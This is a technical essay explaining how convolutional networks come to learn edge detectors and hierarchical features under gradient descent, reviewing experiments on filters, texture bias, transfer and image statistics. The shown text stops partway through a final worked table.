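# How convolutional networks come to learn edge detectors and hierarchical features under gradient descent, and what the geometry of training explains

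## What it means to learn features, and for features to be hierarchical

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model used mainly on images. It passes an image through a series of layers, each of which computes new grids of numbers from the grids before it, until the last layer gives an output such as the label "cat" or "truck". Researchers were already using such networks for character recognition in the 1990s. They became widespread after a deep one beat the best earlier results in the ImageNet image-classification contest in 2012 (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016, *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*).

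A convolutional network's weights, the numbers that determine what each layer computes, start out random, and training adjusts them. After training on photographs, the first layer usually responds to edges and colour contrasts, and units in deeper layers respond to more complicated patterns, though nobody programs these detectors in. We need some vocabulary to ask where they come from, and we also need to separate the several claims that the phrase "hierarchical features" combines.

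### The convolutional layer

A colour image is three grids of brightness values, one each for red, green and blue. Each grid is a channel. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, which are small arrays of weights, often 3 by 3 positions across and as deep as the input has channels. The layer lays a filter over one small region of the input, the patch, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products. Then it moves the filter along and does the same again. The result is a new grid with one number per position, called a feature map. A layer with 64 filters produces 64 feature maps, and these are the channels of the next layer's input. (Much of the literature calls a filter a "kernel", a word that has a different meaning in learning theory.)

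Here is one filter with two patches from a single-channel image, where larger numbers mean brighter pixels:

```
filter          flat patch      edge patch
-1   0   1      5   5   5       2   2   9
-1   0   1      5   5   5       2   2   9
-1   0   1      5   5   5       2   2   9
```

On the flat patch, each row gives −5 + 0 + 5 = 0, so the response is 0. On the edge patch, each row gives −2 + 0 + 9 = 7, so the three rows give a response of 21. Brightening the whole edge patch by 10 leaves the response at 21, because the weights add up to zero. Turning the patch on its side, so that the edge runs horizontally, reduces the response to 0. Engineers knew this array as the Prewitt operator long before networks learned similar filters. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) has a smaller example with two weights, 1 and −1. It gives 0 where neighbouring pixels match and 1 or −1 at a black-and-white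 edge, depending on which side is white.

The layer then applies a nonlinearity, a simple function, to each sum separately. Without it, a stack of layers would collapse into a single linear map. The usual choice, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If the edge patch is mirrored so that the bright side is on the left, the sum is −21, which ReLU turns into 0. The unit therefore responds to dark-to-bright edges but not bright-to-dark ones. *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) uses a definition of an edge as "a location of rapid intensity variation". By that definition, a detector should ignore the direction of the change. An ordinary convolutional unit doesn't, so "edge detector" is a slightly loose name for it.

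Many networks also use pooling, which slides a window over the feature map and keeps only the largest value inside it, or the average. Suppose every row of an image reads 2 2 2 9 9 9. The filter above gives 0, 21, 21, 0 as it moves across. The maximum over those four positions is 21, and it stays 21 if the edge shifts by one pixel, so pooling makes the output somewhat less sensitive to small movements.

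In this design, a filter uses the same weights at every position in the image. Dumoulin and Visin write a 3 by 3 filter applied to a 4 by 4 image as a matrix with 64 entries, of which 28 are zero and the other 36 repeat the same nine weights. A unit's receptive field, the region of the image it depends on, widens with depth. With 3 by 3 filters and no pooling, a second-layer unit depends on a 5 by 5 region and a third-layer unit on a 7 by 7 region.

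### The loss and the gradient step

Training needs a score to improve. The loss L(θ) measures how badly the network predicts the training labels when its weights are θ. The gradient ∇L lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased, and a step of gradient descent moves all the weights a little the other way:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

The number η is the learning rate. In practice, people mostly use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, stress that this procedure is fully observable, since anyone can record every weight and gradient. Training is hard to understand because the update rule interacts with the architecture, the data and the starting weights.

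For a first-layer filter w the gradient has a form worth writing out. Let x_p be the patch at position p, so that the filter's response there is w·x_p, and let δ_p be the rate at which the loss changes with that response. The chain rule then gives

∇_w L = Σ_p δ_p x_p

where the sum runs over all positions in all the training images. So each step adds to the filter a weighted sum of image patches. The patches come from the images alone, while the labels and the deeper layers have their effect only through the coefficients δ_p. Much of the disagreement about where edge filters come from is about which of the two does more of the work.

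### Principal components and kernels

If gradient descent builds filters out of patches, the statistics of patches matter, and principal components are the standard way to summarise them. Each patch can be written as a vector of pixel values. The covariance matrix of these vectors measures how strongly each pair of pixels varies together across many patches. Its eigenvectors are the directions that the matrix stretches without turning. Each eigenvalue is the amount of stretch, which for a covariance matrix is also the variance of the patches along that direction. The principal components are the eigenvectors in order of decreasing variance.

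Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar values. If two of them each have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.9, the first principal component is their sum, (1, 1)/√2, with variance 1.9, and the second is their difference, (1, −1)/√2, with variance 0.1. Apart from its length, the second component is the textbook two-weight edge filter, and it points in the direction in which the data vary least. So it is not obvious that a learning rule trained on image patches should arrive at it.

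Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik proved in 1989 that the squared-error loss of a network without nonlinearities has a unique minimum, which is a projection onto the leading principal components of a covariance matrix of the training data. Kunin (2025) reproduces the result in the lecture slides *An Introduction to the Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*.

In learning theory, a kernel is a function K(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are. The simplest is the dot product x·x′. A kernel method predicts the label of a new input from a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs. Training sets the weights but does not change the kernel.

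### The lazy regime and the feature-learning regime

A feature is a function of the input, such as the edge response above. Its value can be a single unit's activation or the projection of a layer's activations onto a direction. A layer's representation of an input is its full set of activations for that input. Kunin's informal definition of a feature also requires that the model use it to make predictions, which is much harder to check than whether a unit responds to edges.

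A network can fit its training data without changing its features to any noticeable extent. Call the initial weights θ₀. If training moves the weights only slightly, a first-order expansion describes the network well:

f(x;θ) ≈ f(x;θ₀) + ∇f(x;θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

Here ∇f(x;θ₀) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, at initialisation. For a given input it is a fixed list of numbers, one per weight. The model on the right is therefore linear regression on fixed features, even though those features depend on the image in a complicated way. The output can change a lot even when each weight barely moves, because there are so many weights. If a million weights each have a gradient of 1 and each shifts by 0.00001 in the same direction, the output moves by 10.

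*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) named this lazy training, in which the weights follow nearly the same path as those of the linearised model until training stops. The paper showed that the behaviour comes from the scale of the model's output, whereas earlier work had tied it to very wide networks. If the output of almost any model starts at zero and is multiplied by a large factor α, the weights move only about 1/α over a fixed stretch of training. Simon and colleagues repeat one of the paper's experiments, in which a student network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate a teacher with three. With α = 0.1, the student's weights grow and gather around the teacher's three directions. With α = 30, the loss still falls, but the weights hardly move.

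The lazy regime is equivalent to a kernel method. Its similarity function is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), K(x, x′) = ∇f(x;θ₀)·∇f(x′;θ₀), which measures how much a gradient step on example x′ changes the output at x. In the feature-learning regime, which many authors call "rich", this kernel changes during training. Kunin writes, "If there is feature learning, then the NTK must change!" A changing kernel is weaker evidence of feature learning, since a kernel could change without becoming better suited to the task. The rich regime is interesting because the effective kernel moves towards the function the network has to learn, as *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes it.

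In the lazy regime, a convolutional filter that starts as random noise is still random noise after training. A clean edge detector in a randomly initialized layer is therefore visible evidence that training has left the lazy regime, at least in that layer.

According to work reviewed in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026), the scale of the initial weights, overall and relative to one another across layers, gives a continuum of behaviour between lazy training and feature learning. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) stresses that a very wide network need not be lazy. Simon and colleagues explain that even an infinitely wide network learns features if the last layer's weights are scaled down in proportion to 1/width instead of 1/√width.

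Simon and colleagues call the definition of feature learning "much debated", but they think everyone agrees that the hidden activations for a given input must at least change from their initial values. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025), however, counts as features certain quantities it constructs for the lazy regime, which evolve during training and capture correlations between data points. Perhaps they deserve the name, but they don't explain the origin of edge filters, because the filters themselves barely change in the lazy regime.

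### Three senses of "hierarchical"

In the weakest sense, features are hierarchical if the patterns that units prefer grow more complex with depth. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) measures this in vision transformers, which don't confine early units to small regions of the image. The researchers took the five images that most strongly activated each neuron, scored their visual complexity automatically, and averaged the scores by layer. Complexity rose steadily with depth in every model except DINOv2, where it peaked in the middle layers, dipped, and rose again at the end. The paper adds that in convolutional networks the trend is "enforced by design", which seems about half right. The design limits the complexity of early features, since a first-layer unit with a 3 by 3 view can't respond to a face, but it doesn't guarantee that later features will be more complex.

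In a more demanding sense, features are hierarchical when the network computes later features from earlier ones in a way that affects its output. Some version of this is true of any deep network, because every layer takes its input from earlier layers. The claim is therefore informative only when it specifies which features are combined and how. For example, a corner detector might add a vertical-edge response to a horizontal-edge response, and disabling either response might change the predicted label.

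The last sense is about learning. The data have a hierarchical structure, and the network uses it to learn from fewer examples. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, similarly define hierarchical learning as representing a complicated target function through a sequence of simpler ones to reduce the number of examples and the computing time.

Features can grow more complex with depth without composition or efficient learning. In an untrained convolutional network with random weights, deeper units have larger receptive fields and receive the image through more nonlinearities, so we would expect the images that activate them most to be larger and more intricate, even though the network has learned nothing. Even after training, a deep unit may respond most strongly to elaborate images while the network's output depends only on colour.

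A network whose layers match the hierarchy in its data can still learn inefficiently if it doesn't learn features. In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) trained deep networks on an artificial classification task with a known hierarchy. The number of examples the networks needed grew as a power of the input size in the feature-learning regime, but exponentially in the lazy regime, even when the network's layers matched the levels of the task one for one.

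There is some evidence that networks learn features in order of depth, with edges first, then textures, then objects. In *SVCCA* (2017), which introduced a method for comparing representations, layers near the input settled into their final form first, with the exception of the very top layers. Freezing the lower layers one after another during training saved computation and improved accuracy on new images. But it is unclear why early layers settle. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) points out that the existing explanations partly contradict each other. One is that early layers stop changing because they have reached a good state, and another is that they stop because the gradients reaching them have become small.

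A layer that settles early can still depend on the layers above it for its final features. Allen-Zhu and Li trained only the first layer of AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 contest, for 80 passes through the data, until it stopped improving. They then trained all the layers together for another 120 passes, which improved the first-layer features further.

### Three questions about a learned feature

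Suppose the vertical-edge filter from the worked example appears in a trained network. We can confirm that it is there by examining the weights and what the unit responds to, but we can't determine from these why training produced it. The statistics of the image patches might have been sufficient, fitting the labels might have required it, or the random starting weights might have made it more likely to form, and the finished filter would look the same in each case. Distinguishing these explanations requires changing the images, the labels or the training procedure and checking whether the filter still forms. Simon and colleagues observe that researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the mechanisms inside trained networks, have generally prioritized describing those mechanisms over explaining how they form.

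Testing whether the task needs the feature at all requires a comparison with a network that lacks it. Chizat and colleagues made such a comparison for learned features in general. They widened two standard convolutional networks, VGG-11 and ResNet, and trained them on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, both normally and in the lazy regime.

| Method | Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
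|---|---|
| ResNet, normal training | 91.0% |
| VGG-11, normal training | 89.7% |
| Fixed random features | 84.2% |
| Fixed hand-designed features | 82.3% |
| VGG-11, lazy regime | 61.7% |
| ResNet, lazy regime | 56.7% |

The gap of 28 percentage points between the two VGG-11 rows overstates the benefit of learned features, because the lazy networks did not even fit their training images (VGG-11 got 61.0% of them right). Chizat and colleagues attribute this to a badly conditioned optimisation problem, and they cite another group's specially designed linearised network that reached 77.4%. A fairer comparison is with the best fixed-feature method, random features, which reached 84.2%. Normally trained VGG-11 beats that by 5.5 points, and some of the gain may come from data augmentation, which the fixed-feature methods did not use. Lazy training also freezes every layer at once, so the experiment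 doesn't show how much of the gain, if any, comes from learned edge filters in the first layer.

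## What is found in the layers of trained convolutional networks

In the familiar account, a trained convolutional network detects edges in its first layer, then textures, then parts of objects, then whole objects. Most of the evidence for this account dates from 2012 to 2014. The observations have held up fairly well, but later experiments, several from 2025, have changed what we can conclude from them.

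### Stripes and colour blobs in the first layer

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes AlexNet, whose first layer has 96 filters, each 11 by 11 pixels across three colour channels. The filters started as small random numbers. After the whole network had trained for about 90 passes through 1.2 million labelled photographs, they were a mixture of coloured blobs and stripes of many orientations and widths.

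To fit into memory, the network was split between two graphics processors that exchanged information only at certain layers. The 48 filters on one processor were mostly insensitive to colour, and the 48 on the other were mostly colour-specific. The same division appeared on every run, though which processor got which kind varied. So the random starting weights don't determine what kinds of filter form, at least at this coarse level, but the wiring affects where they form.

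The usual name for the striped filters is "Gabor-like". A Gabor function is a wave that fades out away from its centre:

g(x, y) = A · exp(−(x² + y²)/2) · cos(2πfx + φ)

Here A is the strength of the wave, f its frequency and φ its phase. Shifting, rotating and stretching this pattern gives the rest of the family. When φ = 0, the filter has a bright stripe in the middle with darker stripes beside it, so it responds to lines. When φ = 90°, one side is bright and the other dark, which makes the filter a smoother version of the Prewitt edge filter.

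Bertoni, Montobbio and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs*, measured how closely learned filters resemble Gabor functions. They trained a network on greyscale CIFAR-10 images, with an extra one-filter layer in front to imitate an early stage of animal vision, and fitted a Gabor function to each of the 64 filters in the next layer. The 48 best-fitting filters had a mean correlation of 92.6% with their fits, though some of that agreement comes from the flexibility of the fit, which adjusts about eight numbers to match 49 weights. Some of the other filters had more complicated shapes that were neither Gabor functions nor blobs.

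Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) write in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* that these filters are so common that finding anything else in a network trained on photographs raises suspicion of "poorly chosen hyperparameters or a software bug". The filters also appear under training objectives that use no labels, and any explanation has to account for this.

The filters a network learns still depend on its architecture. Zeiler and Fergus noticed in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) that AlexNet's filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns, with little in between. They shrank the filters to 7 by 7 pixels and moved them 2 pixels at a time instead of 4. The new filters were more distinctive, and the share of images whose correct label was missing from the network's top five guesses fell from 18.1% to 16.5%. *Striving for Simplicity*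 (2014) describes a network without pooling layers in which Gabor filters appeared only in the third layer.

First-layer filters alone can't show hierarchy in any of the three senses, because a hierarchy needs at least two levels. They are the bottom level that the familiar account assumes.

### Do these filters detect edges?

Whether a single filter can detect edges depends on how strictly we define edge detection. A filter's response changes sign when the edge is mirrored, so its responses to edges of random colours and directions cancel on average, and no threshold on a single weighted sum will separate those edges from noise. Minh Le and Subhradeep Kayal prove a version of this in *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks*.

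They then tested the units of a trained VGG-16, a deeper relative of the VGG-11 network. For each of eight angles, they generated 10,000 edges in random colours and the same number of noise patches. They set each unit's threshold to the value that worked best on these same images, so the scores are upper bounds. Guessing would score 0.50.

| Layer | Region of the image a unit sees | Accuracy of the best unit, across eight angles |
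|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 3 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 5 × 5 | 0.60–0.63 |
| 3 | 9 × 9 | 0.87–0.98 |
| 4 | 11 × 11 | 0.82–0.97 |
| 5 | 15 × 15 | 0.81–0.93 |

The second layer's poor score is more surprising than the first's. Le and Kayal also trained a tiny network directly on the task of telling 45° edges from noise, and three hidden units were enough for 99.9% accuracy. VGG-16's second layer therefore has the capacity for colour-independent edges, but training on photographs did not produce them there. In the third layer, some units respond to edges of one orientation, much like cells in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys, while many others show no preference. (The paper is inconsistent about the training images, naming ImageNet in the text and CIFAR-10 in the caption to these results, so I wouldn't lean on the second decimal place.)

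The result supports a modest version of the idea that hierarchy is composition, since detecting edges of any colour requires combining several colour-specific responses, which takes depth. It doesn't show that the network's output uses those detectors. A smaller VGG-style network that Le and Kayal trained on CIFAR-10 classified 82.8% of ordinary test images correctly, but only 32.7% of their colour negatives. When they replaced its first layer with units built to respond to edges regardless of colour, it classified 77.5% of the ordinary images and 76.3% of the negatives correctly. The ordinary network's output evidently depends heavily on colour, even though edges alone are enough for most of its accuracy.

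### What excites the deeper layers

From the second layer on, a filter's inputs are feature maps, so we can't view its weights directly as a picture. Zeiler and Fergus instead traced individual activations back to the pixels. They kept one activation and set all the others in its layer to zero. Then, working back layer by layer, they returned pooled values to the positions of the maxima, applied ReLU, and applied the same filters, transposed. They did this for the nine strongest activations of randomly chosen feature maps.

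The second layer responded to corners and combinations of edges and colours, and the third to text and textures such as mesh patterns. The fourth layer was more class-specific, responding to features such as dog faces and birds' legs. The fifth responded to whole objects in varying poses, including keyboards and dogs. One fifth-layer map responded to images that seemed to have nothing in common, but the reconstructions showed that it was responding to the grass in the background.

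These reconstructions are the classic evidence that preferred patterns grow more complex with depth. The evidence is decent, but the method has a built-in bias. Each reconstruction reuses the positions of the maxima in one image, so it will look somewhat like a piece of that image whatever the unit computes.

Zeiler and Fergus also found that deeper features make object categories easier to separate. They froze the trained network and fitted a linear classifier to the activations of one layer at a time, using 30 training images per class from a different dataset, Caltech-101. Accuracy was 44.8% with the first layer and rose to 66.2% with the second, 72.3% with the third, 76.6% with the fourth and 86.2% with the fifth.

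With the same 30 images per class, a network trained from scratch reached only 46.5% accuracy, against 86.5% for the pretrained one. This is the closest these early studies come to showing hierarchy in the sense of learning from fewer examples. But the pretrained network had already seen 1.3 million other photographs, and the comparison does not test whether its advantage depends on hierarchical structure in the data.

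The most informative experiment on composition slid a grey square across an image and recorded how the network's feature maps and output changed. Covering a Pomeranian's face sharply reduced the probability of the label "Pomeranian", so the network was using the dog and not just the scenery. In a picture of a car, however, the strongest fifth-layer map responded to lettering on the bodywork while the output was most sensitive to the wheel, so the most prominent feature in a visualisation may not be the one that most affects the answer.

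Zeiler and Fergus also retrained AlexNet with layers missing. The top-ranked label was wrong for 40.5% of images with the full network, 45.4% without two middle convolutional layers, 44.8% without the two large layers near the output, and 71.3% without all four. So depth matters a lot, as we would expect if later layers combine features from earlier ones, but the experiment doesn't show which features the network combines.

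### Texture, shape and small patches

If a network assembles edges into parts and parts into objects, its classifications should depend on the object's shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) with images whose shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They made 1,280 of these images by style transfer, a technique that repaints one image with the textures of another, and showed them to people and to four ImageNet-trained networks. When an answer matched either the shape or the texture, it matched the shape 95.9% of the time for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

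The preference for texture depends on the training images and isn't forced by the architecture. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, keeping the labels, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images gave 81% shape answers, compared with 22% for one trained on the original images.

They also tested BagNets, which Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge had designed as a variant of ResNet-50 in which each unit receives input from only a small patch of the image. Each network in the table below was tested on the same kind of images it was trained on, and an answer counts as correct if the right label is among the network's five highest-scoring labels.

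| Network | Largest patch seen | ImageNet | Repainted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | no added limit | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 | 70.0% | 10.0% |

A 9 by 9 patch is less than 0.2% of a standard 224 by 224 input. A network that can't relate an eye to an ear, let alone a head to a body, still gets 70% on a task with 1,000 classes. This result fits poorly with the last steps of the familiar account. ImageNet mostly doesn't require a network to compose parts into objects, so high accuracy is not evidence that it has done so. The network may still compose smaller features within the patch, and the right-hand column suggests that larger-scale composition becomes important once local texture stops being informative.

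For several years "texture bias" was the standard summary of these results. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute it in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They object to forcing a choice between texture and shape. A network that could identify 90% of objects from texture alone and 85% from shape alone might still pick the texture label for nearly every image where the two conflict, and we would wrongly conclude that it hardly used shape.

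Burgert and colleagues instead suppressed shape, texture or colour and measured how much performance suffered. By this test, convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. Modern training methods and newer architectures, such as the 2022 convolutional network ConvNeXt, substantially reduce that reliance. Models for medical images depend more on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images depend more on texture.

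I think the newer method is the better measure of what a network uses, since conflict images only show which cue the network favors when two disagree. But the two sets of results disagree less than the papers' titles suggest, because a BagNet can also detect local shape. The older claim that holds up best is that these networks get much of their accuracy from small regions of the image, which is still evidence against the view that they assemble whole objects from parts.

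### Which layers carry over to a new task

Yosinski and colleagues tested how useful each layer's features are for tasks other than the one they were learned on. They split ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into halves A and B and trained an eight-layer network on each. Then they copied the first n layers of the network trained on A, froze them, and trained new upper layers on B. As a control, they did the same with layers copied from the network trained on B.

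The first two layers transferred almost perfectly. Accuracy dropped slightly at the third layer and more from the fourth to the seventh. It also dropped in the control, especially at layers four and five, even though the control's transferred layers came from a network trained on the same task. Training the new upper layers had not recovered the way the original upper layers worked together with the layers below. Yosinski and colleagues call this fragile co-adaptation. Its loss explains most of the drop in the middle of the network, and the specificity of the features becomes the main cause only at layers six and seven.

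Splitting the classes into man-made and natural things instead increased the drop in accuracy at the last transferred layer from 8 to 25 percentage points. Freezing random filters was worse still, with accuracy falling quickly for one or two random layers and reaching near chance for three, although the three-layer version failed to train and might have done better with other settings. This partly answers the question that the lazy-training comparison left open, because in this network, at least, learned filters in the first layer gave better accuracy than random ones.

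A feature can be both general and complex, so the transfer results are weak evidence about whether patterns grow more complex with depth. Co-adaptation is better evidence for composition, because it means that later layers depend on the particular features in earlier layers.

*The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* (Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues, 2025) challenges the conclusion many people drew from this work, that filters become more specialised with depth. It studies networks that split each convolution into two steps. A depthwise filter covers one input channel instead of all of them, and a separate pointwise step then mixes the channels at each position. In ConvNeXt, the depthwise filters are 7 by 7 grids that we can inspect directly at any depth.

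Babaiee and colleagues repeated the man-made and natural split with ConvNeXt Tiny. They transferred all the depthwise filters from the man-made network to the natural one, froze them and trained everything else. Accuracy was 86.9%, the same as without transfer. Shuffling the filters across layers lowered accuracy only to 86.2%, and repeating the filters of the first three layers throughout the network did not lower it.

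These numbers concern filters, whereas Yosinski and colleagues transferred features. Even a plain depthwise filter computes something about dog faces if its input channel already encodes them. With C channels and k by k filters, the depthwise step has k²C weights and a simple pointwise step has C². For the 768 channels in the last stage of ConvNeXt Tiny, that is 37,632 against 589,824. The new network could therefore relearn nearly all of its channel mixing and build entirely different features from the same spatial filters. Freezing the pointwise layers instead lowered accuracy, but so did freezing pointwise layers from the same dataset, so we can't tell whether specialisation or co-adaptation caused the drop.

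Their test on ResNet-50, which has ordinary convolutions, is a fairer challenge to the 2014 result. ResNet-50 kept 92.5% of its accuracy with all 49 convolutional layers transferred. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 kept much less, closer to what the original eight-layer network kept. Babaiee and colleagues argue that if specialisation were inherent in depth, the deeper networks should show more of it. That seems right but incomplete, because the larger networks also end in 2,048 channels instead of 512, which gives a new classifier four times as many features.

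In a follow-up, *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, the same group (Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues, 2025) compressed the depthwise filters of many trained networks and drew 50 representative ones. They discarded these one by one, starting with those whose removal reduced accuracy least, and a second, finer round of the search left eight. They then replaced all 49,632 filters in the largest ConvNeXt V2 with scaled and shifted copies of those eight. Without retraining, accuracy fell from 86.3% to 82.8%, whereas eight random filters gave about 0.1%, which is chance.

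They also trained ConvNeXt V2 Tiny from scratch with the eight filters frozen, and it reached 82.7%, against 82.5% for normal training. The random-filter control doesn't extend to this experiment, because swapping poor approximations into a finished network would break it in any case, while a network trained from scratch with eight frozen random filters might do much better.

Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, describe the eight filters in terms of classical image processing. One is a Gaussian blur and one sharpens the image. Two are edge filters that take smooth horizontal and vertical derivatives, and the other four take very fine, off-centre differences between neighbouring pixels. Idealised versions built from formulas worked almost as well in the network as the learned filters.

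Edge filters occur at every depth in these networks. In the first layer, they detect where brightness changes, and in deep layers, they detect where a complicated feature begins or ends. This is compatible with layers composing simple features into more complex ones, but the complexity comes from mixing channels, since the spatial filters stay simple throughout the network.

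## How image statistics shape the first-layer filters

Gradient descent builds first-layer filters out of image patches, so the patches may matter more than the labels, and almost any training objective might produce edge filters. Two experiments from the 1990s make this plausible, because they produced edge filters from photographs without using labels.

### Edge filters without labels

Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, wanted to explain why cells in the visual cortex of mammals respond to bars and edges at particular positions and angles. They described each image patch as a sum of basic patterns φ_i, with coefficients a_i that differ from patch to patch, and minimised

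‖patch − Σ_i a_i φ_i‖² + β Σ_i S(a_i)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty, weighted by β, that is lower when a few coefficients carry most of the activity. With S(a) = log(1 + a²), for example, the penalty before weighting is 0.69 for the coefficients (1, 0) and 0.81 for (0.71, 0.71), which have the same sum of squares. The algorithm finds the best coefficients for each patch with the patterns held fixed, then moves the patterns a small step down the gradient. This method is called sparse coding. Olshausen and Field ran it on 16 by 16 patches from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. The 192 patterns started out random, and nearly all became short stripes, each with its own position, orientation and width.

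In *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, Bell and Sejnowski (1997) used a different objective, independent component analysis (ICA). ICA looks for filters whose responses are statistically independent, so that knowing one response gives no information about the others. Their algorithm passes each response through an S-shaped function and adjusts the filters to spread the outputs as evenly as possible over their range. When the S-curve suits the data, this also makes the responses independent. The algorithm learned 144 filters from 17,595 patches of 12 by 12 pixels, and most of the filters were localised and oriented.

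Principal components of the same kind of data look quite different. Olshausen and Field got waves that extend across the whole patch, and the components looked identical when they randomised the images' phases, which shifts the waves that make up a photograph relative to one another. This destroys every edge but preserves the covariance of the pixels, because an edge consists of waves of many frequencies that line up in one place, and covariance does not depend on how they line up.

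Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, found that edge filters have little advantage as an efficient code for images. The oriented ICA filters removed only about 3% more redundancy than a random set of filters with uncorrelated responses, and they did worse than principal components in a test of how accurately a limited number of bits can reproduce a patch. Searching for independent responses does lead to edge filters, but the need for an efficient code is a weak explanation of them, even in models designed to find such a code.

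### The energy profile

A classification network has no explicit objective of sparseness or independence. To find out whether image statistics determine its filters anyway, we need a way to compare one set of filters with another. Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, use what they call the energy profile. If u_i is the i-th principal component of the image patches and w_1 to w_K are the filters, then

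e_i² = (1/K) Σ_k (w_k·u_i)²

So e_i is the root-mean-square response of the filters to the pattern u_i. The principal components of photographic patches are close to waves, so the profile shows how sensitive the layer is to each spatial frequency, from coarse to fine. Random initial filters have a roughly flat profile. Trained filters respond most to intermediate frequencies and weakly to very coarse or very fine ones.

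Chowers and Weiss compared profiles by their correlation, which is 1 when two profiles have the same shape. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces.

| Profiles compared | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, different random seeds | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| VGG-11, different first-layer widths | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| VGG-11 and ResNet-18 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
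| VGG-11, true labels and random labels | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| VGG-11, after and before training | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.18 |

The most surprising comparison is with a network trained on random labels. Each training image is given a label at random, so the network can only memorise which image has which label. No kind of filter is better than another for recognising these categories, yet the first layer ends up with nearly the same profile. The profile therefore can't depend on the filters being useful for recognising objects.

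Chowers and Weiss also froze the first layer at its random starting values and trained the remaining layers on CIFAR-10. Deep VGG networks performed about as well as with a trained first layer, on both training and new images, but shallower networks performed worse with the frozen layer. The later layers evidently compensated for the random filters. Learned edge filters therefore contribute almost nothing to accuracy in deep networks with small first-layer filters.

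This seems to conflict with the transfer experiments of Yosinski and colleagues, in which accuracy on ImageNet fell quickly when the first layer or two were random. The size of the filters may explain the difference. VGG's first layer has 64 filters with 27 weights each (3 by 3 positions in three colours), so a random set almost certainly preserves all 27 dimensions of the patch, at least before the ReLU. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters for patches of 363 numbers, so a random set discards most of the patch, and later layers can't recover what is lost.

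### A formula for the profile

*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2020) gives part of the explanation with a symmetry argument. If the inputs are Gaussian and the labels are random, reversing the sign of every input's coefficient along one principal component doesn't change the distribution of the data or of the initial weights. Gradient descent works the same way after the reversal, so the distribution of the trained weights doesn't change either. But the reversal flips the sign of any correlation between the weights along that component and the weights along another, so that correlation must be zero. On average over training runs, the weights therefore have the same principal components as the data.

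The argument doesn't determine how large the weights are along each component. In experiments by Maennel and colleagues, this size first rose and then fell as the component's variance increased, for both real images and artificial data. They left the exact shape of this curve open.

Chowers and Weiss derived a formula for it in a model with one convolutional layer and no nonlinearity. The network averages the filter responses over all positions and filters, and trains on the squared error. Its output therefore depends only on the average patch in the image and the average filter. Every filter receives the same gradient, so the analysis only has to follow the average filter.

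Let a_i be the average filter's component along u_i, let λ_i² be the variance of the patches along u_i, and let b_i be the average product of the label and the patch coefficient. If the patches within an image are uncorrelated with one another, each component changes independently of the others:

a_i(t+1) = a_i(t) − η(λ_i² a_i(t) − b_i)

(The learning rate η absorbs some constants here.) Starting from zero, the steps form a geometric series, which adds up to

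a_i(t) = b_i · [1 − (1 − ηλ_i²)^t] / λ_i²

The labels enter only through b_i. If they have no real correlation with the patch coefficients, b_i would be zero for an infinite training set. In a finite one, there is always some correlation by chance, and its typical size is proportional to λ_i. Substituting this gives

e_i ∝ λ_i · |1 − (1 − ηλ_i²)^t| / (η²λ_i²)

The factor η² is the same for every component, so it doesn't affect the shape of the profile. The formula also assumes that the initial weights are small enough to ignore.

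Here is the formula for a learning rate of 0.5 and two components, a coarse pattern with λ = 1 and a fine one with λ = 0.1:

| Step | e for λ = 1 | e for λ = 0.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 10 : 1 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 2.0 | about 2 : 1 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 15.8 | about 1 : 4 |
| limit | 4.0 | 40 | 1 : 10 |

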